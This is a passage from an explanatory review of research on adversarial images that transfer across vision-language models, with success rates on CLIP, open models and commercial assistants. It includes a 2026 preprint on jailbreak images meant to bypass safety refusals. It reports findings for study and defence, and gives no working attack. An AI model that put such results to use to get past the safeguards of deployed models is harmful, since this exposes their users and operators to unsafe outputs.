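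The attack's success also depended on the image encoder. In a preliminary test, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a standard version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, but only 45% and 39% of the time on two encoders outside the CLIP family. The attack may therefore partly exploit weaknesses specific to CLIP.

Results for newer commercial models are mixed:

- *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), from February, reports that direct transfer to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 is less effective than transfer to open models. Its tests on the commercial models therefore combined several surrogates.
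- *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), from June, found that images made on a model for matching pictures with text also affected the answers of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Its attack did better than an earlier one in 67% of the cases it counted for Claude 3.5 and 62% for GPT-4o. These figures compare two attacks and are not success rates.
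- *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), from July, found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. The attack altered both the image and its caption, then asked the model whether they matched, so the result does not concern images alone.

The July preprint also tested open models. One existing attack succeeded 64.7% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 66.6% on the 7-billion-parameter version, and 91.1% on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. Size made little difference within the Qwen family, as with VGG-16 and VGG-19. The difference between Qwen and LLaVA was larger, but it may not come from design alone, because the two also differ in training.

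*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, a February 2026 preprint, found that images intended to bypass safety refusals hardly transferred to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured success rate went from 24% without an attack to 26% with one for GPT-5, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The preprint attributes the weak transfer to the commercial models being at least about ten times larger than the surrogate model used to create the images. It could not test this explanation with a surrogate of similar size, and the models may also differ in training data, design and safety training.
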